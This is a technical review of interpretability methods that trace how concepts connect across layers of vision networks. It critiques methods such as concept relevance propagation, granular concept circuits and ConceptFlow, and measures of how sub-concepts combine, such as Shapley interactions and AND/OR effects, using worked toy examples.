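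However, the comparison did not include interlayer TCAV, so it doesn't show how much better the new links are than interlayer TCAV's. In the layers reported, the reconstructed activations differed from the originals by 37% to 69% of the originals' length, so the links describe an approximation of what the network computes. Because the alignment score uses cosine similarity, a concept that doubled the later activations without changing their direction would seem to contribute nothing.

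## What do links between channels measure?

The Visual Concept Connectome has to estimate the links between its concepts because each concept involves many channels. Two single channels in neighbouring layers are already linked by a grid of filter weights in the network.

### Circuits read from weights

Olah and colleagues read these grids by hand in InceptionV1. They call a small set of connected channels and the weights between them a circuit. In one circuit, a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later, more refined one with the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero, so the later channel responds most when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they lower the later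 channel's activation.

The car detector has a similar structure. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three channels with the largest weights into the detector represent wheels, windows and car bodies. Because each link is a grid of weights instead of a single number, it also shows where each part should be.

Weights have clear advantages as links because they are part of the network's computation, they are the same for every image, and their signs distinguish support from inhibition. They also let researchers test an explanation of how a channel works. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation of it, and the result behaved much like the original, which would have been unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

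But an earlier channel's contribution to a later one depends on its activation as well as the weight between them, so the weight alone doesn't measure it. A weight of 0.5 on an activation of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the later channel, while a weight of 0.1 on an activation of 3 adds 0.3. Some weights are also only approximate, because many links in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate layer. For these, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. They also mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

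### Relevance through a chosen channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) multiplies each weight by the activation it acts on, so its links describe one image at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the backward pass that Chormai and colleagues also used. If channel j has relevance Rⱼ, the earlier channel i receives

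Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the earlier activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight and zⱼ is the sum of all the products aᵢwᵢⱼ that enter channel j, before its ReLU. The shares therefore add up to Rⱼ. (The formula leaves out the constant that each filter adds.)

Suppose earlier channels for curves, dark surfaces and glass contribute 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3 to a wheel channel, for a total of 1.5. Their shares are then 80%, 40% and −20%. If the wheel channel has a relevance of 3 for the car logit, they receive relevances of 2.4, 1.2 and −0.6.

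Ordinary LRP does this for all channels at once, so a curve channel's relevance mixes what it adds to wheels with what it adds to everything else. CRP keeps the relevance of one chosen channel, sets the relevance of the other channels in its layer to zero, and continues backwards from there. Summing the results over all locations gives one number for each link.

Achtibat and colleagues show the result as a graph. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the graph starts from a channel in VGG16's last convolutional layer that they name "animal on branch". The most relevant channels in the two layers before it respond to things such as horizontal wood, knobby brown surfaces and colourful feathers. These channels are ingredients of the later channel's response because their shares of relevance are calculated from the weights and activations that produced that response in the photograph.

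Between neighbouring layers, a share also predicts how much the later channel's activation would fall if the earlier channel were removed. Removing curves would lower the wheel channel's input from 1.5 to 0.3, a fall of 80%. The prediction fails when the removal makes the input negative, because the ReLU then sets the activation to zero. Curves and dark surfaces together have a share of 120%, but removing both can lower the activation by only 100%.

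Shares also become hard to interpret when large inputs cancel. Inputs of 5 and −4.9 leave a total of 0.1, so their shares are 5,000% and −4,900%. LRP users commonly adapt the rule to avoid such values, but then the shares depend partly on how they adapt it.

A link's share also depends on the class being explained. Suppose a photograph contains two wheels, and curves supply 80% of the wheel channel's input at the front one and 40% at the rear one. If only the front wheel is relevant to the predicted class, the link from curves has a share of 80%. If both are equally relevant, the share is 60%. CRP therefore measures how much each channel contributes to the wheel channel where the wheel channel supports a particular prediction, and the result may differ between "car" and "bicycle" in the same photograph.

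The experiments mostly test parts of the method other than the links between channels. In one, Achtibat and colleagues found channels in a VGG16 network that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. They set the 20 most relevant ones to zero, one after another, and the results indicated that the watermark helped the network but did not determine its answer. In another, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, they were right in 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of the cases where it had not. With the best of four heatmap methods, they were right in 75% and 53%. These are good results for relevant channels and their heatmaps, but neither experiment removes a link between two channels.

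Published relevance percentages may not be shares of a whole layer's relevance. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn CRP's output into text. In its example of an American chameleon, five concepts have relevances of 40.62%, 21.35%, 21.29%, 8.60% and 8.14%. These add up to exactly 100%, although the method selected only the five most relevant channels in the layer. They are probably shares of the top five's total, so the largest concept, "lizards", may supply much less than 40% of the layer's relevance.

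### Automated visual circuits

Rajaram and colleagues score links over a set of example images, because tracing links for one image does not show which of them a network uses for a concept in general. To score a link, they multiply the size of the earlier channel's activation by a gradient, which measures how fast the overall strength of the later channel's map changes with that activation, and average the result over the images. A link gets a high score only if the earlier channel is active on the examples and the later channel is sensitive to it. They do not divide the score by the later channel's total, so it is not a share of that total.

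The method builds a circuit by choosing a fixed number of channels in each layer. It makes an initial selection from the scores, then goes back and forth through the layers. In each layer, it keeps the channels whose links to those already chosen in the next or previous layer have the highest total scores. It stops when the selection no longer changes.

Using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and five channels per layer, the method recovered the car detector and its window, body and wheel channels, a circuit that people had already found by hand. It also found other channels that respond to cars. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one circuit.

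A better test used a network with a known hierarchy. Rajaram and colleagues placed pictures of two things, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, side by side on a plain background and defined each pair as a class. They made 20 classes from ten kinds of picture and retrained InceptionV1 to recognise them. If the method finds the circuit for "tabby", damaging that circuit should affect every class that includes a tabby and no others.

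They damaged only the links inside a circuit. To do this, they set the circuit's channels in one layer to zero, computed the next layer, and then restored every channel there that was outside the circuit to its original activation. The rest of the network therefore received the same input as before.

Cutting the links of randomly chosen channels, or of the channels with the largest weights, had a negligible effect on accuracy. Cutting the links of the most active channels had a significant effect, and cutting those of channels chosen by the new score had a much larger one. After the researchers cut the "sports car" circuit, pictures of a sports car beside a loafer were about equally likely to get any of the class labels that included a loafer, so the network seemed to still recognize the loafer but not the car.

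This is some of the best evidence for links between channels, because the experiment intervenes on the links and compares the score with a serious alternative, the most active channels. Large weights failed, which fits the earlier point that a weight does not show how active a channel is. This failure is not evidence against reading circuits by hand, because a person doing so also checks what each channel responds to.

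However, the experiment tests links in groups, so it cannot show whether the score of any one link is accurate. The hierarchy is also simple, because a combined class pairs two complete objects, such as a tabby and some pyjamas. The circuits for a combined class overlapped heavily with those of its two parts, but a network could build a wheel from curves and dark surfaces quite differently.

In a practical test, the method found the channels that a CLIP network used to read text. The researchers removed these channels to protect the network from misleading labels on photographs of traffic lights, such as the words "green traffic light" over a red one. Accuracy on such photographs rose from 3% to 87% after they removed 6% of the links in one layer.

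### One channel muted at a time

*Granular Concept Circuits* sets a channel to zero and records how much the activation of each channel in the next layer falls. This measures the effect of a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of small ones.

The method starts from a single photograph and selects the channels that are unusually active in it, which means that the photograph ranks in the top 1% of all images for that channel. Each of these channels is the start of a circuit. Suppose that muting a curve channel lowers a wheel channel from 5 to 3, lowers a clock channel from 8 to 2 and raises a corner channel from 1 to 2. The method records falls of 2 and 6 and counts the rise as zero, so it discards inhibition. It then divides each fall by the total of 8, which gives link weights of 25% for the wheel and 75% for the clock. (The printed formula does not state what the total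 covers, but the algorithm compares the next-layer channels of one source, which implies this reading.)

The method keeps a link between two channels only if its weight is unusually large and the images that most activate the two channels overlap more than average. For example, if three of the ten images that most activate the curve channel are also among the ten that most activate the wheel channel, the overlap is 0.3. The method then repeats this search from each newly linked channel until it finds no more links.

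The overlap test removes links that people would find hard to interpret, but it could also remove links to channels that a later channel depends on. For example, the strongest images for a curve channel might show arches and plates but no wheels, even if every wheel detector depends on that channel. The test favours links between channels that respond to similar images. Several of the published circuits consist of such links, including one that goes from blue tones to blue scales and textured blue surfaces. These circuits describe a concept becoming narrower from layer to layer, which is more like listing its subtypes than listing the simpler features it is built from.

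To test the circuits, the researchers muted all of a circuit's channels and measured the logit on 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared this with muting the same number of channels at random or only from outside the circuits:

| Network | Nothing muted | Random channels | Outside the circuits | In the circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
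| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

Muting the circuits lowered the logit by about 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random channels and 1.6 for channels outside the circuits. (The paper labels these averages as percentages, but they are differences between logits.) The circuits clearly contain channels that matter. But they begin with the channels that respond most unusually to the photograph, whereas many random channels will be nearly inactive, so muting them changes little. Muting the most active channels, as Rajaram and colleagues did, would have been a harder comparison.

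A second experiment tested the links in the last block of ResNet50. Removing the strongest links first lowered the network's performance, and adding the strongest first raised it. The curves for Rajaram and colleagues' method were slightly steeper, but removing the granular circuits caused the larger overall drop in performance. Muting a channel is therefore not obviously a better way to rank links than multiplying its activation by a gradient.

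The circuits can also help explain a mistake. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Muting a circuit for concepts typical of soccer balls raised the logit for schipperke, as did strengthening a circuit for concepts typical of schipperkes.

In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the links appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. The study measured how plausible the circuits look, not how faithful they are.

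*Granular Concept Circuits* mutes channels one at a time because testing every combination of N channels would take 2ᴺ runs, or about 10¹⁵⁴ for a layer with 512 channels. The paper calls its score a first-order approximation. If either of two curve channels is enough to activate the wheel channel, muting one won't lower the wheel channel's activation, and the method will find no link from either. Interaction indices are meant to detect such cases.

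### Correlated concepts in neighbouring layers

*ConceptFlow* attaches several labelled concepts to each filter instead of treating the channel as one concept. The concepts are grouped into levels. The 21 concepts for handwritten digits range from strokes, through shapes such as corners, to the digits themselves. The 49 concepts for ten kinds of animal range from colours and textures, through body parts and habits, to the animals.

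The network includes a module that scores how relevant each concept is to an image. The paper calls this score concept attention. To find the concepts of one filter, the method generates an image of the pattern the filter has learned, overlays it on a photograph and runs the result through the whole network. The resulting concept scores become the filter's concept attention for that photograph. A first-layer filter can therefore score high for "digit 7" even though it covers only 3 by 3 pixels. The score measures how the whole network responds when the filter's pattern is stronger, not what the filter itself detects.

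The method then compares two filters in neighbouring layers by ranking all the images by one filter's score for "corner" and again by the other's score for "digit 7". It computes Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *ConceptFlow* ignores the sign, so a correlation of −0.9 counts as 0.9. If the value passes a threshold, the method draws a flow from "corner" to "digit 7" between those filters. A pathway between two filters consists of all the flows between them.

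Finally, a transition matrix turns the correlations into proportions:

Tᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ₁ + Pᵢ₂ + … + Pᵢₙ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the size of the correlation between concept i in the earlier filter and concept j in the later one. The method adds a tiny constant to each correlation. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, and the paper interprets Pᵢⱼ as the probability of moving from concept i to concept j.

The calculation links two filters without using the weights between them. Some of the resulting sequences still look reasonable. For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7". But most sevens have corners, so the scores for "cornered shape" and "digit 7" may rise and fall together whether or not one filter affects the other. Channels with similar activity can also have different roles. Achtibat and colleagues found several VGG16 channels that responded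 to buttons on a remote control. The channels for round buttons supported the remote control class, while one for keyboard keys counted against it.

Some flows run from a higher-level concept to a lower-level one, such as from "digit 7" in one layer to "corner" in the next. *ConceptFlow* calls these flows "backward", and calls a pathway "bidirectional" if it contains both backward and forward flows. These names refer only to the levels that people assigned to the concepts. The networks are feed-forward, so even in a "backward" flow, information moves from an earlier layer to a later one.

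Bidirectional pathways were the most common kind. Two-way communication between concepts is impossible in these networks, although the paper suggests that it helps the network refine its features. The frequency of these pathways is also unsurprising, because one flow of each type is enough to make a pathway bidirectional. In the digit experiment, the method considered the 15 most active concepts of each filter, which gives more than 200 possible flows between two filters.

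The pruning tests are more informative because they change the network. The researchers set the weight between two filters to zero if a pathway connected them, and lowered the threshold step by step to remove more weights. They compared the results with those from removing weights that had no pathway and from a standard pruning method that selects weights by size.

The digit network had three layers and distinguished even digits from odd ones with 99.6% accuracy. Removing a few pathways did little harm, but when the share of removed weights approached 30%, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Removing nearly 95% of the weights outside the pathways still left accuracy at around 60%. The pathways therefore pick out weights that matter to this network. Pruning by size caused a more gradual decline, but such methods normally remove the smallest weights first to limit the harm. Removing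 the same number of weights at random would have been a fairer comparison.

In the animal experiment, a five-layer network distinguished carnivores from herbivores with 83.9% accuracy. Removing pathways lowered this to as little as 40%, while the other two methods lowered it to about 60%. The two classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that always gives the larger class is right 60% of the time, and one that always gives the smaller class is right 40% of the time. Each of the three damaged networks may therefore have been giving one answer for every image. Because 40% is worse than guessing, the paper takes it as a sign that removing pathways damages the network's "essential semantic structures". Removing pathways did not cause the steepest decline in this experiment either.

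Removing the weight that connects two filters also removes every concept flow between them. The experiments therefore test whether the pair of filters matters, but they cannot confirm that "corner" in one filter leads to "digit 7" in the other.

### Shares of a source and shares of a target

The percentages from these methods answer different questions. In the earlier example, muting the curve channel lowered the wheel channel by 2 and the clock channel by 6. Suppose that muting a spoke channel lowers the wheel channel by 1 and has no effect on the clock channel. The falls can then be divided in two ways:

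| Link | Fall | Share of the source's effects | Share of the target's falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve to wheel | 2 | 25% | 67% |
| Curve to clock | 6 | 75% | 100% |
| Spoke to wheel | 1 | 100% | 33% |

Dividing a link's strength by the source's total shows where the earlier channel's influence goes. All of the spoke channel's influence goes to the wheel channel, but only a quarter of the curve channel's does. Dividing by the target's total shows what the later channel depends on. The wheel channel depends twice as much on curves as on spokes. Using the source's shares to compare its inputs would wrongly make spokes seem four times as important as curves.

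*Granular Concept Circuits* and *ConceptFlow* divide by the source's total, so their link weights can be accurate without showing what a concept is made of. CRP divides by the target's total, as FaCT does when it reports that "curve" contributes 2.9% of "wheel".

Dividing by the source's total also discards the size of the effects. Falls of 0.002 and 0.006 become 25% and 75%, as do falls of 2 and 6. Likewise, in *ConceptFlow*, correlations of 0.02 and 0.06 give the same proportions as 0.3 and 0.9, if those are the only two in the row. The methods' thresholds may remove some weak links, but the remaining weights still can't be compared between sources.

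*ConceptFlow* adds up these shares for each target to measure what it calls transition mass, the total flow towards a later concept, and reports that high-level concepts receive more of it in deeper layers. The problem remains, because a concept can gain transition mass simply by having sources with few other effects. In the example above, the wheel would receive 1.25 and the clock 0.75, although the clock's total fall is twice as large as the wheel's.

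For circuits found by muting, this is easy to fix by dividing the original falls by the target's total instead, since those falls are available before the method divides them. Dividing by columns would help *ConceptFlow* less, since its numbers would still be correlations.

### Circuits built from sparse features

Another weakness of all these links is that one channel may respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives this as a reason to build circuits from features found by sparse methods. This approach began with language models, and recent versions for images mostly use transformers.

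*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a network block's output from its input. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, and later blocks read from that total. A later feature's score is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier component. An earlier feature's direct contribution to that score is its strength multiplied by the dot product of the vector it adds to the total and the vector the later feature uses to read the total.

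These terms describe what the later feature is made of, as CRP's do, and they can link layers that are far apart. But the sum is exact only while the later feature stays among the 1,024 with the highest scores, because the transcoder sets all the others to zero. If removing an earlier feature pushes the later one out of that group, the later feature's activation drops to zero rather than decreasing by the calculated amount. The direct term also leaves out any influence that passes through the blocks in between. The same calculation would be less accurate in ResNet50, which also adds each block's output to a running total but applies a ReLU after every addition.

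*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests its circuits by intervention. It manually groups features with similar functions and adds up the links between groups. In one experiment, suppressing the features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed both the later features and the final output to concepts related to Earth. This is direct evidence that earlier concepts affect later ones, though replacing whole groups does not check the size of each link.

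Sparse features still need such tests. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a feature's strongest images can look coherent even if the feature has no effect on later layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an autoencoder does not reveal a unique set of features. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer could therefore give different graphs, with different numbers on their links.

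Other recent work keeps the network's own components. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) select connections between the main components of a vision transformer. They point out that many methods for vision identify important neurons or features without modelling the connections between them. To test a circuit, they remove the object from an image, paint over the gap and run the network on the result. They then restore the original signals only along the circuit's connections and check whether the network recovers its answer. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) mainly examine how far a circuit depends on the example images. They select channels in two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet101, and select links only in a language model.

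## Do link weights say how sub-concepts combine?

A graph may show equally strong links from "wheel" and "body" to "car" without showing how the two combine. The car concept might activate only when both parts are present, activate fully when either is present, or get half its activation from each. Hiding the wheels would remove the activation in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and halve it in the third.

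Published graphs do not show how sub-concepts combine. *ConceptFlow* describes an animal network in which flows lead from "black" and "furry" to body parts such as "tail" and "claw", then to traits and habits such as "muscle" and "fast", and finally to "seal". Each number in a transition matrix relates one earlier concept to one later concept, so the matrix cannot show whether "seal" needs several traits at once.

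### A wheel, a body and three rules

An invented example with a known answer makes it possible to check each measure. The wheel strength w and the body strength b run from 0 to 1, and a later layer computes the car strength y by one of three rules:

- Both needed: y = max(0, w + b − 1)
- Either enough: y = min(1, w + b)
- Average: y = (w + b)/2

Under every rule, y is 0 when neither part is present and 1 when both are present at full strength. When only one part is present, at full strength, y is 0 if the rule needs both parts, 1 if either is enough, and 0.5 if the rule averages them. Removing the wheel from a complete car therefore lowers y by 1, 0 or 0.5, respectively.

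A TCAV-style score is the fraction of images in which slightly increasing w, the wheel value, would raise y. For images where w + b exceeds 1, the gradient is 1 under "both needed", 0 under "either enough" because y has already reached its maximum, and 0.5 under "average". The scores are 1, 0 and 1, so "both needed" and "average" get the same score. For images where w + b is below 1, the scores are 0, 1 and 1, so "either enough" and "average" get the same score.

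The Shapley value of the wheel is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Under the three rules, this is (0 + 1)/2, (1 + 0)/2 and (0.5 + 0.5)/2, all of which equal 0.5. Integrated gradients, which the Interlayer Concept Graph uses for its links, would also give 0.5, because on the straight path from no parts to both, the gradient is 1 for half of the way under the first two rules and 0.5 all the way under the third.

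For the total Sobol index, let w and b vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both parts are needed, the mean of y is 1/6 and the mean of y² is 1/12, so the variance is 1/12 − 1/36 = 1/18. With b fixed, varying w alone gives a variance of b³/3 − b⁴/4, which averages 1/12 − 1/20 = 1/30 over all values of b. The index is therefore (1/30)/(1/18) = 0.6. Replacing w with 1 − w and b with 1 − b turns "both needed" into 1 minus "either enough" without changing the variances, so the second rule also gives 0.6. For the average, each part supplies half of the variance. The two indices sum to 1.2 under each of the first two rules, which shows that the parts interact but can't distinguish one rule from the other.

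The quantity that describes the combination directly is the interaction term:

y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0)

The interaction between two parts is the output with both present, minus the output with each part alone, plus the output with neither. It equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if both parts are needed, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either is enough, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 if the output is the average of the two.

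| Measure | Both needed | Either enough | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall on removing the wheel | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of positive gradients, w + b above 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index of each part | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Interaction term | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The fall in the car concept's strength when the wheel is removed also takes three different values here, but it identifies the rule only if we already know that the two parts matter equally. The fall would also be 1 if the car concept's strength simply equalled the wheel's, and 0 if it equalled the body's. The interaction term is correctly 0 in both cases, because the parts are not being combined.

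The link weights in *Granular Concept Circuits* would not distinguish "both needed" from "average" here. Each weight is a share of the source's effects. If the wheel concept feeds only the car concept, falls of 1 and 0.5 both give a weight of 100%.

The interaction term is limited because it depends on both the image and the scale of the output. When both strengths are 0.5, it is 0 under every rule. To see the effect of scale, suppose an output is 1 with neither part, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both. The interaction term is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the term is 0. Two concepts can therefore interact in a probability but not in a logit, or the reverse.

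### Removing a part and restoring it

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study the same three rules in language models in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They call the rules AND, OR and ADDER gates and ask which of them a circuit search can find.

Most searches start with a normal run of the network and disable one connection at a time. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains that this misses OR gates because every input starts switched on, and switching one off breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate. Starting with a corrupted run and restoring one connection at a time finds OR gates but misses AND gates.

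In the car example, removing the wheel from a complete car lowers y by 1, 0 or 0.5, and restoring it to an empty image raises y by 0, 1 or 0.5. The fall minus the rise is 1, −1 or 0, which is the interaction term. Chen and colleagues use a coarser version of this comparison. They label a connection AND if they find it only by removal, OR if they find it only by restoration, and ADDER if they find it by both.

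They tested the labels on GPT-2 small, a language model, in a task where it must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Removing two connections into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one connection into an OR gate did little damage, and removing a second connection into an ADDER gate did more damage than removing the first alone. The labels therefore predicted the results of an experiment that was not used to assign them. The AND gates typically joined paths with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined paths with the same function, which suggests that the paths into an OR gate back each other up.

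The proportions of the three gates are much less certain. One search method found nearly equal numbers of each, and another found far more ADDER connections. Some ADDER gates also get the wrong label if removal and restoration select different numbers of connections. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two numbers equal as a practical convention, though nothing requires them to be equal in a network.

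### A third part

With three parts, even removal and restoration together can fail. Suppose the car strength is 1 if at least two of wheel, body and window are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one part from a complete car leaves the strength at 1, and adding any one part to an empty image leaves it at 0, so none of the three parts would appear to matter in either search.

The interaction between wheel and body now depends on the window. Without the window, the interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the car needs both wheel and body. With the window, the term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one is enough.

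The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over such contexts. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula for parts i and j out of n:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

The sum runs over every set S of other parts, and Δᵢⱼ(S) is the interaction term with S present. A positive index means the parts complement each other, and a negative one means they are redundant. With three parts, each of the two contexts has a weight of ½, so the index for wheel and body is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, even though the two parts interact strongly, in opposite directions, in the two contexts.

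In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this cancellation by averaging separately over contexts of each size. In the example, their measure gives 1 for contexts with no other part and −1 for contexts with one other part. They applied it to image patches, words and 3D points in many kinds of network. Interactions were strong when very few or nearly all other patches were visible, and weak in between.

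Deng and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible contexts. With 12 patches, a pair has one context containing none of the other ten patches, 252 containing five of them, and one containing all ten. They prove that the training signal for an interaction becomes less consistent as the number of contexts grows. But the measure itself may produce part of this pattern, because an average of 252 terms with mixed signs will usually be smaller than a single term.

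Other indices divide the effects of larger groups differently. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the 1999 index dropped the requirement that the scores add up to the output, and later indices restored it in different ways. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the Shapley–Taylor index assigns the effects of larger groups to the largest groups it reports. The Faithful Shapley index instead uses the scores that best approximate the outputs. For the three-part car, a Shapley–Taylor index limited to pairs gives each pair ⅓, so the wheel and body have an interaction of 0 by one standard index and ⅓ by another.

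These formulas can also be applied to parts other than image patches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Neuron Shapley, which computes Shapley values for filters inside a network. The parts could also be the concepts of an early layer, with the strength of a later concept as the output. Most published experiments instead measure how image regions interact in the final prediction.

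### AND and OR interactions between image regions

The largest body of such experiments comes from the group of Quanshi Zhang, who also worked on the decision trees and weighted sums described earlier. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, assign an effect to every set S of input parts:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(T) is the network's output when only the parts in T are visible. For two parts, the sum is the interaction term. For the three-part car, it is 1 for each pair and −2 for all three parts together, which gives the correct total of 3 − 2 = 1.

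Ren and colleagues proved that these effects reproduce the network's output for every way of masking the parts. The proof would hold for any function, including one that returns random numbers, because masking n parts gives 2ⁿ outputs and the method computes 2ⁿ effects to match them. The claim is interesting because the effects are sparse, meaning that most are close to zero.

They also tested whether the method recovers known rules, such as a sum of products of yes-or-no inputs. The largest effects matched the true groups with a perfect overlap score of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the Shapley interaction index. This result follows almost by definition, since a product of such inputs is an AND rule. In a more informative test, they trained two small networks to copy known AND and OR rules. The method scored 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the index.

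Expressing "either enough" with AND effects alone takes three numbers: 1 for the wheel, 1 for the body and −1 for the pair. Later versions of the method therefore add OR interactions, which count if at least one part of a group is visible, so a single OR effect of 1 can express it. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) describes how the method splits each output between AND effects and OR effects, and adjusts the split to make the total size of all effects as small as possible. For "either enough", that total is 3 with AND effects alone and 1 with the OR effect.

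Two descriptions can tie for the smallest total. When each part is either fully present or absent, the average rule can be written as "half for the wheel plus half for the body" or as "half if both are present, plus half if at least one is". Both descriptions give the same output in all four cases, and both use two effects with a total size of 1. But the first contains no interaction between the parts, while the second contains only interactions.

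Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, themselves raised the worry that the effects might be a mathematical transformation with no further meaning. They argued that the same groups of parts would then have little reason to matter in different images or networks. They found that 30 to 100 groups usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong effects in images or other inputs of the same class. Between two networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of the strong effects reappeared, depending on how strong an effect had to be to count. For groups drawn at random, the figure was usually below 5%. Random groups of the same sizes as the real ones would have been a harder comparison.

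Li and Zhang also looked for cases where the pattern fails. In a network for tabular data, wrong labels and noisy inputs made the effects transfer less well. They also recoloured photographs so that birds were always blue and backgrounds always red. Networks trained on these images relied much less on groups of regions, as expected if colour alone gave the answer.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) report the most recent experiments in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They tested four convolutional networks, VGG-16 and three ResNets, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they divided an early layer's map into 25 blocks and chose the 10 with the highest average activation. They then ran the rest of the network with every combination of those 10 masked, always leaving the other 15 visible.

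Ten blocks give 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. Across these networks and others for text and 3D shapes, the average number of strong effects ranged from about 10 to 79. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match. The search is designed to favour few effects, but 100 effects could not have reproduced 1,024 outputs so closely if the outputs had no simple structure.

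Small groups also seem more reliable than large ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of a set of images and checked which effects appeared in both. More than 70% of the total effect of single blocks was shared, compared with about 33% for groups of six. Part of the difference may be measurement error. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that small noise in the outputs can strongly change the effects of large groups. The effect for ten parts adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent error of about 0.01, the effect will typically be off by about 0.32.

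Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to describe a network and are not fully equivalent to the function it computes. They also stress that the interactions belong to the whole network and not to particular neurons, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know how "wheel" forms between two layers. Masking a block removes everything in it, so the method cannot separate the roundness of a wheel from the darkness of its tyre. One experiment, on a network that detects glasses, used nine recognisable regions of a face, such as the nose and the left eye. The effects still describe only how the regions influence the answer, not the concepts in between.

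### The smallest sets of concepts that suffice

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses concepts inside the network. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when one erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if none of its concepts is superfluous, so one image can have many such sets of different sizes.

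Applying this to the car example requires a threshold. If the network answers "car" when y is at least 0.6, the sets are:

| Rule | Sets that suffice | Sets whose removal changes the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both needed | {wheel, body} | {wheel}, {body} |
| Either enough | {wheel}, {body} | {wheel, body} |
| Average | {wheel, body} | {wheel}, {body} |
| At least two of three | every pair | every pair |

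The sets distinguish "both needed" from "either enough", and they recover the three-part rule that removal and restoration did not reveal. But the average looks like "both needed" at this threshold and would look like "either enough" at a threshold of 0.4. A yes-or-no answer also leaves out the size of the contributions.

Checking whether a set of concepts suffices would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts. The method avoids this by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original answer, so a single run with all the other concepts erased is enough. The paper reports experiments that support this assumption, but a concept that counts against a class could violate it. For example, a wheel might suffice for "car" when everything else is erased, but restoring a pair of handlebars might change the answer to "bicycle".

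The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, as well as CLIP, with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. The concept vectors came from CLIP's text encodings, and a linear map connected these to each of the other networks. The single concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the correct classification of a ship, and "forest" was enough for a deer.

For ResNet18, one search found an average of about 43 sufficient sets of concepts per car photograph. A second search, which also tried sets from other car photographs, found about 548. An image therefore has no single explanation, and the number of sets found depends on how extensive the search is. Still, for each of the four groups of images the paper analyses in detail, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer sets to cover every image in the group, and sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets.

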